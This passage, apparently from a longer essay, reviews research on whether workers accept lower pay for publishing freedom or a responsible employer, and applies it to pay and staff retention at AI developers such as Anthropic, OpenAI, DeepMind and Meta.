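Whereas Stern measured the discount that employers obtained, Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, measured what individual scientists would accept, using a survey of 1,400 life scientists about to enter the job market. According to their extended abstract of *The Price of Silence*, they asked each scientist for the lowest pay they would take for industry research jobs that differed only in their publishing opportunities. For example, a scientist who would accept $80,000 where she can publish and $95,000 where she can't values publishing at $15,000.

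These prices varied widely. Some scientists would give up publishing for nothing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. Those who wanted careers in industry cared about it least. A later version, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would do so for free.

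That is hard to reconcile with a 25% discount. In Rosen's theory, the pay gap only has to be large enough to fill the jobs that lack the valued feature. About 9% of Stern's offers forbade publishing. If a third of the scientists heading for industry don't mind such a ban, they could fill all of those jobs without extra pay, and the discount should be close to zero. Perhaps Stern's biologists cared more about publishing than most, or secretive employers paid more for some other reason. The discount could also be partly chance, since only around ten offers forbade publishing. The survey is also weak evidence because its pay cuts were hypothetical, so the scientists' answers had no consequences for them.

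Sauermann and Roach also found that the best scientists cost more even when they are allowed to publish. Those who considered themselves highly able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing, but they also expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. Suppose an average scientist would accept $80,000 with publishing and $85,000 without, while a top one would accept $100,000 and $120,000. Allowing publishing saves the company $20,000 on the top scientist, but she still costs $20,000 more than the average one.

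The main benefit of allowing publishing may therefore be better applicants. Sauermann and Roach think that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists unless they let them publish. If the ablest AI researchers feel similarly about safety, a careful developer could hire better staff even if it didn't save on wages. But the survey doesn't show that they do. Abler scientists tend to care more about publishing partly because they win more credit from it, and it isn't obvious that abler researchers also gain more from working for a careful company.

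Roach and Sauermann (2011), in *The Price of Silence*, also found that scientists who valued publications mainly for their job prospects asked for less money to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes sense, because a higher salary makes up for weaker career prospects better than it makes up for losing the chance to contribute to science.

### Pay over a whole career

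A pay discount at the start of a career may not last. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) compares US scientists and engineers with doctorates who did basic or applied research in universities or industry, using 33,776 observations from surveys between 1995 and 2006. Average salaries, in 1995 dollars, ranged from about $55,000 for basic researchers in universities to about $79,000 for applied researchers in industry.

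Part of this difference reflects what people want from a job. The surveys asked scientists to rate the importance of several job features on a four-point scale. Other ratings being equal, an extra point for salary was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower chance of working in a university. An extra point for contribution to society was associated with an 11-point higher chance, and the figure for independence was similar. This somewhat supports the idea that people with a social purpose end up in lower-paid work. However, the scientists gave their ratings after choosing their careers, so some may have come to value what their jobs offered.

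In industry, basic researchers earned about as much as applied researchers for most of their careers. Agarwal and Ohyama suggest that Stern's discount may hold only in the first few years. They attribute this to companies making basic and applied scientists work closely together, which raises the output of both. In universities, basic researchers started on the lowest pay of all but caught up with people in industry by the end of their careers, so their low early pay was partly an investment in skills.

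This is only an indirect test of Stern's result, because a company can let applied researchers publish or stop basic researchers from publishing. Only 1,194 of the observations came from basic researchers in industry. Agarwal and Ohyama also compared different people, so ability bias might hide a lasting discount.

Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found that the pay gap between universities and industry fell from 28% to 13% once they allowed for differences between the people who chose each. These differences made the discount look larger than it was, whereas in Stern's data such differences had hidden it. So a comparison of average pay at AI developers could overstate or understate the discount, and there is no safe way to guess which.

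They also estimated what university scientists could earn in industry. The estimates were lower for those who spent more time on research and higher for those who spent more time on development. Specialists in AI safety may also have lower outside earnings. If few other companies want a specialist's skills, she may have a low salary without accepting less than she could earn elsewhere.

### From research freedom to safety

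Stern thought other professional values might affect pay in the same way. He asked whether doctors accept less from organizations that provide better care, and whether lawyers accept less from firms that do pro bono work. Concern about AI could be another such value. But Stern warned that biologists with PhDs may be an extreme case. Safety also differs from publishing in several ways that affect the likely pay discount.

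Publications help a scientist's career because they carry her name and she takes them with her when she leaves. *Who makes, who breaks* (Balsmeier and Pellens, 2014) found that publishing raised young scientists' chances of staying in academia. Williams notes that Stern's paper doesn't rule out career concerns as the source of the apparent taste for science. Stern controlled for promotion prospects, but only with a rating from 1 to 5. If a biologist accepts $15,000 less a year for three years and her publications then raise her pay by $10,000 a year for ten years, she earns more overall and hasn't given up money for science.

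An employer's reputation for safety probably helps a researcher's later career less than publications do. Experience at any leading AI developer raises her market value, but a rival that hires her for her skills has little reason to pay extra because her last employer was careful. Part of Stern's discount comes from scientists accepting less now to earn more later, which is a reason to expect a safety discount to be smaller. Sauermann and Roach warn that such scientists may demand higher pay or leave once they have their publications. Researchers who accept less for the sake of safety have no such plan, so their discount might also last longer.

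Publishing is also a personal benefit, which a scientist gets only by taking the job. But if a careful developer makes the world safer, she benefits whether or not she works there. So if the developer could easily replace her, she has only a weak reason to accept lower pay for the sake of safety, unless she mainly wants a clear conscience.

Safety and research freedom can also conflict. A careful developer may keep some results secret because they would help others build dangerous systems. If a researcher values the developer's caution at $200,000 a year but would need $80,000 a year to give up publishing, she will accept a pay cut of at most $120,000 a year to work there. But a careful developer may also give safety researchers more freedom to choose their projects than they would have elsewhere.

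Whether a company should give scientists freedom also depends on the value of the work. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein took Stern's discount as the starting point for a 2008 model, which Williams also explains. In the model, a scientist needs z in extra pay to work on an approach she didn't choose. Left alone, she picks the commercially useful approach with probability α. A company that wants to direct her work must therefore pay her (1 − α)z more on average. Directing her raises the chance that she works on the useful approach from α to 1. If that approach succeeds with probability p and success is worth V, the company gains (1 − α)pV on average. So it should direct her work whenever pV is greater than z.

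A drug might be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed, each with a probability of 20%. At the last stage, the project's expected value is $2 billion, far more than the extra pay any scientist would want for giving up her freedom. At the first stage, ignoring later costs, it is only about $1,000, so it is cheaper to let her choose her own work. Leading AI developers already sell what their researchers make, which puts them nearer the last stage. If being careful means letting researchers turn down the most profitable work, the saving on their pay may be tiny compared with the income the company gives up. The saving would compare much better if being careful didn't affect the main products.

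Stern's method could in principle measure the safety discount directly, by comparing offers that the same AI researcher received from careful and less careful developers, but the shares in those offers would be hard to value. Stern recorded only whether an offer included stock options, and just 37% of the biologists' offers for which he had this information did. For AI researchers, a modest error in valuing equity could easily exceed a 13% difference in pay. A survey like Sauermann and Roach's would avoid this problem by asking for the lowest cash salary a researcher would accept from each developer. It would have to hold computing power and freedom to publish constant, or the salaries would reflect those as well.

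## Do workers accept lower pay from a responsible employer?

Most of the benefit of a careful AI developer goes to people who don't work there, whereas a biologist who publishes gets the credit herself. A reputation for safety is therefore more like a reputation for giving to charity or protecting the environment. Economists have studied pay at such employers by running experiments that tell randomly chosen applicants an employer is socially responsible, and by comparing pay records across companies. Most of these studies find that responsible employers can pay less, but estimates of how much less range from under 2% to 44%, and the largest come from the jobs that least resemble AI research.

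### Experiments with online workers

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on people who didn't know they were in a study. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. She randomly chose most of the workers to read about the company's donations to charity. She then asked everyone which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for spending a minute interpreting an image. A computer picked a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept it could do the task, so they had nothing to gain by asking for more than they needed.

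The final sample had 434 workers. On average, those who read about the donations would accept 14.0 cents, while the rest wanted 15.8 cents. This 11% difference is only marginally significant, and it came almost entirely from workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but with it only about 1 cent more. This fits the idea that able people care more about their employer's conduct, but the group that saw no message had just 92 workers, and fewer than a third of them had perfect ratings.

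The workers may have accepted lower pay out of self-interest, because they expected the company to treat them fairly, rather than as a sacrifice for charity. Burbano asked those who had read the message how they interpreted it. Workers who took it as a sign that the company treats its staff well would accept about 4 cents less than those who didn't, whereas feeling good about the donations had no clear effect of its own. An anonymous online worker has good reason to worry that an unknown company won't pay. An AI researcher with a written contract and several offers has less reason to worry, so this part of the effect would probably be smaller for her.

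In the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring freelancers for data entry on the website Elance, where a typical job pays hundreds of dollars. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. This message lowered the average bid by 44%, from $131 to $73.

That figure is probably too high. Only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids from people who hadn't seen the message account for part of the gap. When Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and allowed for differences between applicants, the gap fell to $33. The message also said the company hoped applicants would support its efforts, which some may have taken as a request for a lower price.

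Burbano randomly chose which workers read the messages, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results. However, a worker gave up only 2 cents or $50 once, while a researcher who accepts a lower salary gives up money every year. Burbano suggests, though her experiments couldn't test it, that the effect could be larger in ordinary jobs, because people who work somewhere for years come to see their employer as part of who they are, and other people know where they work.

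### Who applies and how they behave

A responsible employer might also attract more or better applicants. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) describes an experiment in which the researchers set up a company and hired real workers. They advertised the work as socially oriented to some of the more than 1,100 job seekers in the study. This brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% increase in wages would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

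The 36% doesn't measure how much pay workers would give up for a mission, because applying for a job takes little effort. A company with ten posts to fill also may not gain much from having 125 applicants instead of 100. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a mission can replace pay. Hedblom and colleagues found that social responsibility and high wages reinforced each other, so a company might do best to offer both. The socially oriented advertisement also attracted people who valued their free time more, and an employer would have to pay them more for extra hours.

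An employer's social responsibility can also make workers behave worse. List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 20% more of them shirked on their main task when the employer introduced social responsibility. Further tests suggested that the cause was moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. Both experiments can be right, since a responsible employer may attract better workers and still give them an excuse to slack. If researchers felt that joining a careful company was their contribution to safety, they might take less care in their daily work, and the screening model's assumption that responsible people work harder would be wrong for them.

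Highly educated people seem to care more than others about how an employer behaves. *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Brazil's largest job platform on how job seekers respond to companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Applicants valued good practices at about 10% of average wages, more than they valued most other benefits. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people.

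AI researchers are highly educated, so they may care more than average about working for a responsible employer. But that doesn't necessarily lower their pay. When Colonnelli and colleagues put their results into a model of the whole labor market, ESG practices increased the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

### Pay records from Norway and Sweden

Pay records show what employers actually paid, which may be more than the pay people would accept in an experiment. Nyborg and Zhang (2011) combined Norwegian government records with data from a firm that measures companies' reputations as employers. They found that companies with a better reputation for social responsibility paid significantly lower wages, even after adjusting for many other characteristics. Their measure is close to a reputation for safety because it reflects what people believe about a company, whether or not they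 are right. But admired companies may also have friendlier managers or more interesting work, and either could explain the lower pay.

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied nearly all Swedish men who worked in the private sector between 2001 and 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable different industries were, and counted the top fifth of 95 industries as sustainable. They then compared the yearly earnings, including bonuses, of men in sustainable and other industries who had the same occupation in the same year. They could allow for ability unusually well because Swedish men had taken reasoning tests when they enlisted in the military, and a psychologist had interviewed them about traits such as persistence.

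| Comparison | How much less the sustainable employer paid |
|---|---|
| All men, sustainable industries against the rest | 8.4% |
| Only occupations found in almost every industry | 12.7% |
| Men who never moved between the two kinds of industry | 9.7% |
| The same man before and after moving | 5.1% |
| The same man, around a mass layoff at his employer | 5.0% |
| Best-rated company against others in its industry | 4.1% |
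| Best-rated company, following the same man | 1.6% |

Ability bias seems to be a small problem here, although 38% of men in sustainable industries had a university degree, compared with 12% elsewhere. Among men who moved between the two kinds of industry, following the same person over time gave a pay gap of 5.1%, and comparing different people gave 5.0%. In Stern's study of biologists, by contrast, following the same person changed the result completely. The Swedish test scores may already have captured most of the differences in ability, at least among men who moved.

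Krueger and colleagues also tested whether sustainable industries offer better careers or shorter hours. The pay gap was about as large at age 55 as at age 30, so the men didn't accept low pay early in return for high pay later. Full-time workers in sustainable industries didn't work shorter weeks either. However, the gap shrank from about 10% in a man's first years at a company to about 4% after ten years there. A company that keeps its staff longer might save less on each of them, although the men who stay that long are not typical.

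Other differences between industries are harder to rule out. The sustainable industries included education, social work and recycling, and the least sustainable included oil, coal, chemicals and car making. Oil companies might pay well because they earn large profits per worker, even if nobody minds working for them. People may also take jobs in education or social work because they like helping others rather than because they care about the environment.

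Comparing companies within one industry avoids much of this problem and is closer to a choice between two AI developers. The gap is much smaller here, and the 4.1% estimate is only marginally significant. When the economists used each company's environmental score instead of picking out the best-rated one, they found no clear pay difference between companies in the same industry, though a company tended to pay slightly less as its own score improved.

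In the same study, pay was 1.5% to 1.9% higher in years when a company received bad press about its environmental, social or governance record. This is consistent with staff wanting more money to work for a company they thought less of, but part of the increase could be bonuses for dealing with the crisis.

The estimates changed considerably between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023) estimated the gap between industries at 9% to 15% and found that pay rose by 6.5% in the year after bad news. The later estimates are probably better, but the size of the change is a reason not to rely heavily on any one number.

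Workers who value sustainability in an employer may not value every kind of responsibility. The people who rated industries for sustainability also rated them for social responsibility. Once Krueger and colleagues controlled for sustainability and the quality of corporate governance, industries with a high social rating paid about the same as others. People may regard high pay as a sign of social responsibility, which would hide a wage discount. Or workers may care about the environment in particular, in which case the Swedish results are weaker evidence about AI safety.

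The Swedish study also doesn't measure what it costs a company to become sustainable. Krueger and colleagues say they therefore can't tell whether this cost is greater than the saving on wages. An offset ratio, which divides the wage saving by the cost, can't be calculated from their results alone.

### What people say and what they do

Asking people about these preferences is a cheaper way to study them. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked students to compare pairs of similar jobs, such as writing advertisements for a cancer charity or for a cigarette brand, and to say how much extra pay they would need to take the less appealing one. Many said they would need a large premium.

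Students give up nothing by answering a hypothetical question, and they may want to seem principled. Burbano cites earlier research in which people's hypothetical answers differed from their real decisions, particularly when the decisions involved helping others.

Krueger and colleagues collected both survey answers and pay data. In their survey, reported in 2023, people said they would accept about 10% less on average to work for a sustainable employer, and those willing to accept any cut would accept almost 20% less. The 10% average is close to the 5% to 10% gap in actual pay, but the pay gap depends on the marginal hire rather than the average worker. About a third of the men worked in sustainable industries. If half of all workers would accept around 20% less, those industries could fill all their posts from that half, and the gap could well be larger than 8%. So either people overstated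 the cut they would accept, or employers didn't manage to cut pay by that much. The respondents were also young, with a median age of 24, and most weren't Swedish.

Stated preferences may still be a good way to identify who cares most. Burbano describes a 2014 study by Bode and Singh, who asked employees whether they would take a pay cut to work on social projects. Those who said yes were later more likely to apply for the projects and take part. An AI developer could probably learn from a survey which researchers care about safety, but it should be more skeptical of the dollar amounts they give.

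### Do richer workers give up a larger share?

The Swedish findings on skill and earnings can seem contradictory. In the 2023 version, the pay gap was larger for men with higher skills, and a summary by Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2025) described it as especially large for men with high cognitive skills or white-collar jobs. In the 2026 version, the gap was smaller for men with higher earnings. Sustainable industries paid 16.3% less at the 5th percentile of earnings, but only 3.3% less at the 95th.

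Both results could be true, because the percentiles compare men after allowing for skill and occupation. An engineer at the 95th percentile earns far more than other engineers with similar test scores. Leading AI researchers are highly skilled and also earn far more than most people with similar skills, so the two results lead to opposite predictions for them. The gap was about 10% for IT specialists, 12% for executives, 13% for receptionists and 19% for human resources staff, which doesn't show which prediction is right.

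A little theory helps to explain why the answer could go either way. Suppose an extra dollar is worth w^(−γ) to someone who earns w, where γ (gamma) measures how quickly money loses its value as she gets richer. If working for a careful employer is worth k to her, then for small amounts

share of pay she would give up ≈ k × w^(γ − 1)

If γ is 1, she gives up the same share at any income. The share rises with income if γ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table shows what happens to someone who would give up 5% of a $100,000 salary when her outside offer rises to $1 million. (The figures come from the exact calculation, since the approximation fails for large cuts.)

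| γ | Value of an extra dollar when her pay doubles | Share of $1 million she would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 1.6% |
| 1 | Falls by half | 5% |
| 2 | Falls by three quarters | 34% |

Economists often use values between 1 and 2 for money that people spend on themselves. A researcher who can already buy most of what she wants might therefore give up a large share of a million-dollar offer. But a researcher who would donate the extra money is closer to the top row, because her last donated dollar can do about as much good as her first. So very high pay might shrink the discount most among the people who care most about safety.

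The theory holds k fixed, which is probably wrong for AI researchers. A company that offers a researcher ten times as much pay usually expects her to contribute more, so her choice of employer also matters more. She would then be willing to give up more pay to work for a responsible employer.

Richer workers seem more likely than not to give up a smaller share of their pay but more dollars. The Swedish earnings data support this, and a 3.3% cut from $1 million is $33,000, while a 16.3% cut from $30,000 is about $4,900. However, a Swedish man at the 90th percentile earned only about 1.8 times the median, and nobody in these studies is known to have had an offer like those that leading AI researchers receive. Applying the findings to those researchers is therefore a large extrapolation.

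### What could apply to million-dollar offers

The finding most likely to apply to AI researchers is that some workers will accept lower pay from an employer they think is responsible. It appears in experiments and pay records, in several countries, and in jobs lasting a minute as well as jobs lasting decades. It is less certain that more able workers care more about an employer's responsibility. Burbano's evidence for this comes from a small number of workers, and the Swedish evidence changed between versions of the paper. But Colonnelli and colleagues found something similar in Brazil. If the pattern holds for AI, a safety-focused developer would have an advantage in hiring the people it most wants.

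The size of the discount is much harder to apply to AI researchers. The gap of 1.6% to 4.1% between companies in the same industry is a better starting point than the two larger estimates. Burbano's 44% comes from one-off data entry jobs and depends partly on a few high bids. The 8% gap between Swedish industries is more relevant but probably too high for a comparison between AI developers. People largely agree about which industries are sustainable, and Krueger and colleagues got very similar ratings when they repeated their survey with different groups. People don't agree in this way about which AI developers are careful, and a researcher who can't tell which of two companies is more careful has no reason to accept less pay from either.

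The figure could be higher for AI. Someone who believes a careless developer might cause a global disaster has a much stronger reason to avoid working for one than a Swedish accountant has to avoid working for a car maker. But many researchers don't believe this, and a company that needs thousands of staff has to hire some of them.

On a $1 million offer, a 1.6% discount is $16,000, a 4.1% discount is $41,000, and even a 10% discount is only $100,000. Two AI developers' offers to the same person could easily differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to safety, so a discount of this size could exist without being visible in the companies' pay figures.

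## Do safety-focused AI developers pay less or keep staff longer?

Published pay figures don't show that Anthropic pays its researchers less than its rivals do. Its staff do seem to stay longer than OpenAI's or Meta's, but they also owned shares in a company that was rising very fast in value. The clearest case of AI researchers accepting less money for a mission comes from OpenAI's first years.

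### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. It had no shares of its own to give, so it had to compete with Google and Facebook on salary and the appeal of the work. In *Inside OpenAI* (2016), the journalist Cade Metz reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, turned down offers of two to three times what he considered his market value. Ilya Sutskever, another founding researcher, later told Metz that he had turned down pay several times as high as OpenAI's, and that others had done the same.

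These researchers had competing offers at the same time, as Stern's biologists did, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. If OpenAI paid Zaremba his market value, he gave up between half and two thirds of his best outside pay. But he suspected the other companies bid so high partly to stop OpenAI from getting started. A bid like that lasts only a few weeks, so it overstates what he could have earned elsewhere over several years.

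US nonprofits must disclose what they pay their best-paid staff. *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit* (Metz, 2018) reports figures from OpenAI's tax filing for 2016. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. It paid Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000, although he joined only in March, and Pieter Abbeel $425,000 for about half a year. These sums included signing bonuses. OpenAI had 52 employees that year and spent a little over $7 million on salaries and benefits, so these three researchers received more than two fifths of the total.

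Researchers can evidently accept a mission discount without being poorly paid. The discount didn't guarantee that they would stay long, though. Goodfellow returned to Google in 2017, and Abbeel left the same year to start a robotics company.

Competition also pushed up OpenAI's pay almost immediately. Sam Altman told Elon Musk, a fellow OpenAI founder, in an email that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. Altman proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, even though he thought the mission motivated all of them. The email became public through a lawsuit by Musk.

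In 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake, with a cap on how much anyone could earn from it. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and for attracting and retaining talent, and that the new structure would let it offer equity like a start-up's. The theory of the marginal hire predicts roughly this change for a laboratory growing from dozens of people to hundreds. However, OpenAI would probably have needed investors to pay for computing even if its staff had been willing to keep working without equity.

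OpenAI's early recruits also had reasons besides safety to accept lower pay. OpenAI promised to publish its research openly and offered the chance to help found a laboratory with some of the best people in the field. Stern's results suggest that researchers would have accepted some cut in pay just to be able to publish.

### Salaries and total staff costs

Some published pay figures cover only salaries and others include shares, so the same company's pay can look either ordinary or extravagant. Anthropic advertises salaries of up to $405,000 for senior engineers, but Kabir's figure for its staff costs is about $1.3 million a year per worker. Shares account for most of the difference. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended prospectus, puts share-based pay at $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion staff bill for the third quarter. That leaves roughly $450,000 a year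 per employee for salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

If Anthropic paid less because of its mission, the difference might show up in salaries, which are easier to compare than shares. US companies disclose salaries when they sponsor certain foreign workers for visas. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cites figures from filings made before Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025. OpenAI was paying 29 technical staff between $200,000 and $530,000, and Anthropic was paying 14 between $300,000 and $690,000. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was paying four people between $450,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's range was higher than OpenAI's at both ends, but with so few people, this could mean that Anthropic's visa holders were more senior.

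British accounts, by contrast, suggest that Anthropic's staff there cost about half as much per person as OpenAI's in 2024. Both companies have a UK subsidiary that publishes its staff costs, including shares. City AM's *Anthropic* reported that the Anthropic subsidiary spent £24 million on 43 people that year, or about £560,000 each. OpenAI's subsidiary had 55 employees in 2024, and they cost £60.7 million, or about £1.1 million each, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

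The 49% gap is weak evidence of a discount, because there is little reason to think the two groups of staff were alike. OpenAI's UK arm may have employed more senior researchers, and Anthropic's may have had more people in sales. Anthropic's subsidiary had also grown from six people to 43. If these are year-end headcounts, many of the 43 had worked there for just a few months, so dividing by 43 understates the annual cost per person. Dividing by the average of the opening and closing headcounts gives about £980,000 per person at Anthropic and £1.6 million at OpenAI, which reduces the gap to 40%.

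| Company and period | Pay or cost per person | Includes shares? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US visa filings, by mid-2025 | $200,000 to $530,000 | No |
| Anthropic, US visa filings, by mid-2025 | $300,000 to $690,000 | No |
| Anthropic, advertised to senior engineers, 2026 | $320,000 to $405,000 | No |
| OpenAI UK, 2024 | about £1.1 million | Yes |
| Anthropic UK, 2024 | about £560,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | about £2.3 million | Yes |
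| Anthropic worldwide, third quarter of 2026, yearly rate | about $1.3 million | Yes |

Pay at OpenAI's UK office averaged about $3 million for each of its 110 people in 2025, more than twice Anthropic's worldwide average a year later. Of the £258 million total, £168 million was in shares, and salaries alone averaged about £794,000. But OpenAI's figure covers only one office, while Anthropic's covers all 5,300 of its employees, including recruiters and accountants.

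Shares make these comparisons even less reliable. Accountants normally value a share award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the vesting period, so the recorded cost stays the same even if the shares later rise tenfold. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's staff held shares worth roughly $44 million each at the listing price, yet the company could report share costs of about $830,000 a year per employee. Anthropic therefore seems to pay moderately well for the field if we compare staff costs, but better than almost any company ever has if we compare employees' wealth.

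Staff costs as a share of revenue don't show whether safety-focused developers pay less, either. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI's share-based pay rose more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, or 119% of its revenue. Anthropic's entire staff bill was only about 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But 杨 notes that Anthropic's staff cost more than twice its revenue in 2023, so the ratio fell because sales grew enormously.

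None of these figures compares equally able people, so they can't show whether safety-focused developers get a modest discount. The pay gap between similar Swedish companies was 1.6% to 4.1%, which would be $21,000 to $53,000 a year on Anthropic's average cost per employee. A slightly different mix of engineers and salespeople could hide a gap of that size.

Anthropic's high acceptance rates for job offers hint that it isn't pushing pay as low as it could. SignalFire reports that 88% of people offered a technical job there accept, as do 95% of those offered a job in sales or related work. If Anthropic cut its offers until only the most devoted candidates would take them, more people should refuse. Candidates who want more money may drop out before they get an offer, but rates this high still suggest that most recruits would have accepted somewhat less, and that any pay they give up is well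 below what working there is worth to them.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival companies far more than they were earning. *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) reported that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly packages worth at least as much. Meta also reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed the figure. The reported totals usually combine shares and bonuses, and some of the money depends on staying for years. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after one year.

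Some people turned Meta down, including Tulloch at first. Dario Amodei said Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). He thought this was because they believed in the mission. At least seven people had left OpenAI for Meta by then. But Altman also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, played down money too. Chief executives have a reason to say this about their own staff, and AMD doesn't recruit on AI safety.

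A researcher who turns down $100 million for an ordinary salary has a very large mission discount, but her employer saves far less than that. Anthropic refused to match these offers, so if she had left, it would have hired a replacement at its standard rate. By staying, she saves Anthropic the cost of finding that person and does whatever work the replacement couldn't. This could be worth a great deal for a few researchers, but it doesn't lower the pay of the other 5,000 employees.

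### How long people stay

The best-known figures on loyalty come from SignalFire's talent report for 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gives the retention rates:

| Company | Retention rate | Average share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the rates cover two years and that people leave at a steady pace. News reports differ on whom the rates cover. Nolan writes that they cover employees hired over the last two years, whereas Jackson describes the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Jackson's version makes more sense, because someone hired last month has had little time to leave.

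SignalFire follows careers through public professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn. People update these late or not at all, and a profile doesn't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed. SignalFire also invests in start-ups and advises them on hiring, so it gains attention from an appealing story about a start-up that keeps its staff. It wrote its post about the 80% figure with Nick Lewis, who leads sales recruiting at Anthropic. They credit the mission for most of Anthropic's success at keeping people, but they don't say how SignalFire calculated the figure or tested that explanation.

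Anthropic was also small, with 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. If Jackson's description is right, the 80% probably describes only about a hundred people. Chance could easily move the rate for a group that size by four percentage points in either direction, so it could explain the two-point lead over DeepMind. The 13-point lead over OpenAI, which had 375 employees in February 2023, is probably real.

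DeepMind's high retention rate makes it harder to credit Anthropic's to safety. DeepMind kept almost the same proportion of its staff, even though Google's shares were never likely to multiply twentyfold in two years. Bans on joining rivals may partly explain this. Nolan reports that DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they left, while still paying their salaries. Such a ban can make leaving unattractive even to someone who dislikes the job.

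SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If these ratios compare raw numbers of moves, they are partly so high because OpenAI and DeepMind had more people who could leave.

By a rough calculation, differences in size and growth might produce a ratio of 2.4 to 1, less than a third of SignalFire's 8 to 1. Suppose that nobody prefers either company, so the number of moves depends only on how many people could leave one company and how many jobs the other is filling. By Pasricha's count, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would then be proportional to 375 × 215, and moves in the other direction to 85 × 395, which gives the ratio of 2.4 to 1. SignalFire's data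 may cover other years, and if its ratio already compares individual engineers' chances of moving, company size explains none of it. Either way, engineers seem to have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Hires and departures since then

A newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki used public information from August 2026, so the analysis may have missed some people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 of these specialists for every one who left in 2025. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

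These ratios overstate loyalty at fast-growing companies, because a company that doubles in size has to hire many people even if few leave. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. The middle column below shows how many people each company would hire per departure if it grew at that rate and lost 10% of its average headcount each year.

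| Company | Hires per departure if 10% leave | Hires per departure in Zeki's data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.6 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 7.5 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 3.4 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

If their staff were equally loyal, Anthropic's faster growth would still give it a ratio of hires to departures nearly three times DeepMind's. But Anthropic's actual ratio, 22 hires per departure, is much higher than its growth predicts. To reach that ratio while growing by 152%, a company that starts the year with 100 people must hire about 159 and lose only 7, or about 4% of its average staff. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 14%.

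The calculation combines growth rates averaged over several years with hiring ratios for a single year. The mismatch is probably small for Anthropic, because 杨 reports that its total staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is almost the same yearly rate as the longer average. The estimate for OpenAI is less certain. If OpenAI's growth had slowed to 60% by 2025, for example, about 10% of its staff would have left that year, and Anthropic's lead would be smaller.

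People rarely leave a company in their first year, partly because their first shares often vest only at the end of it. At growth rates like these, around 60% of specialists at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have joined within the past year. This probably helps to explain why both companies lose few people, but not why Anthropic loses fewer than OpenAI.

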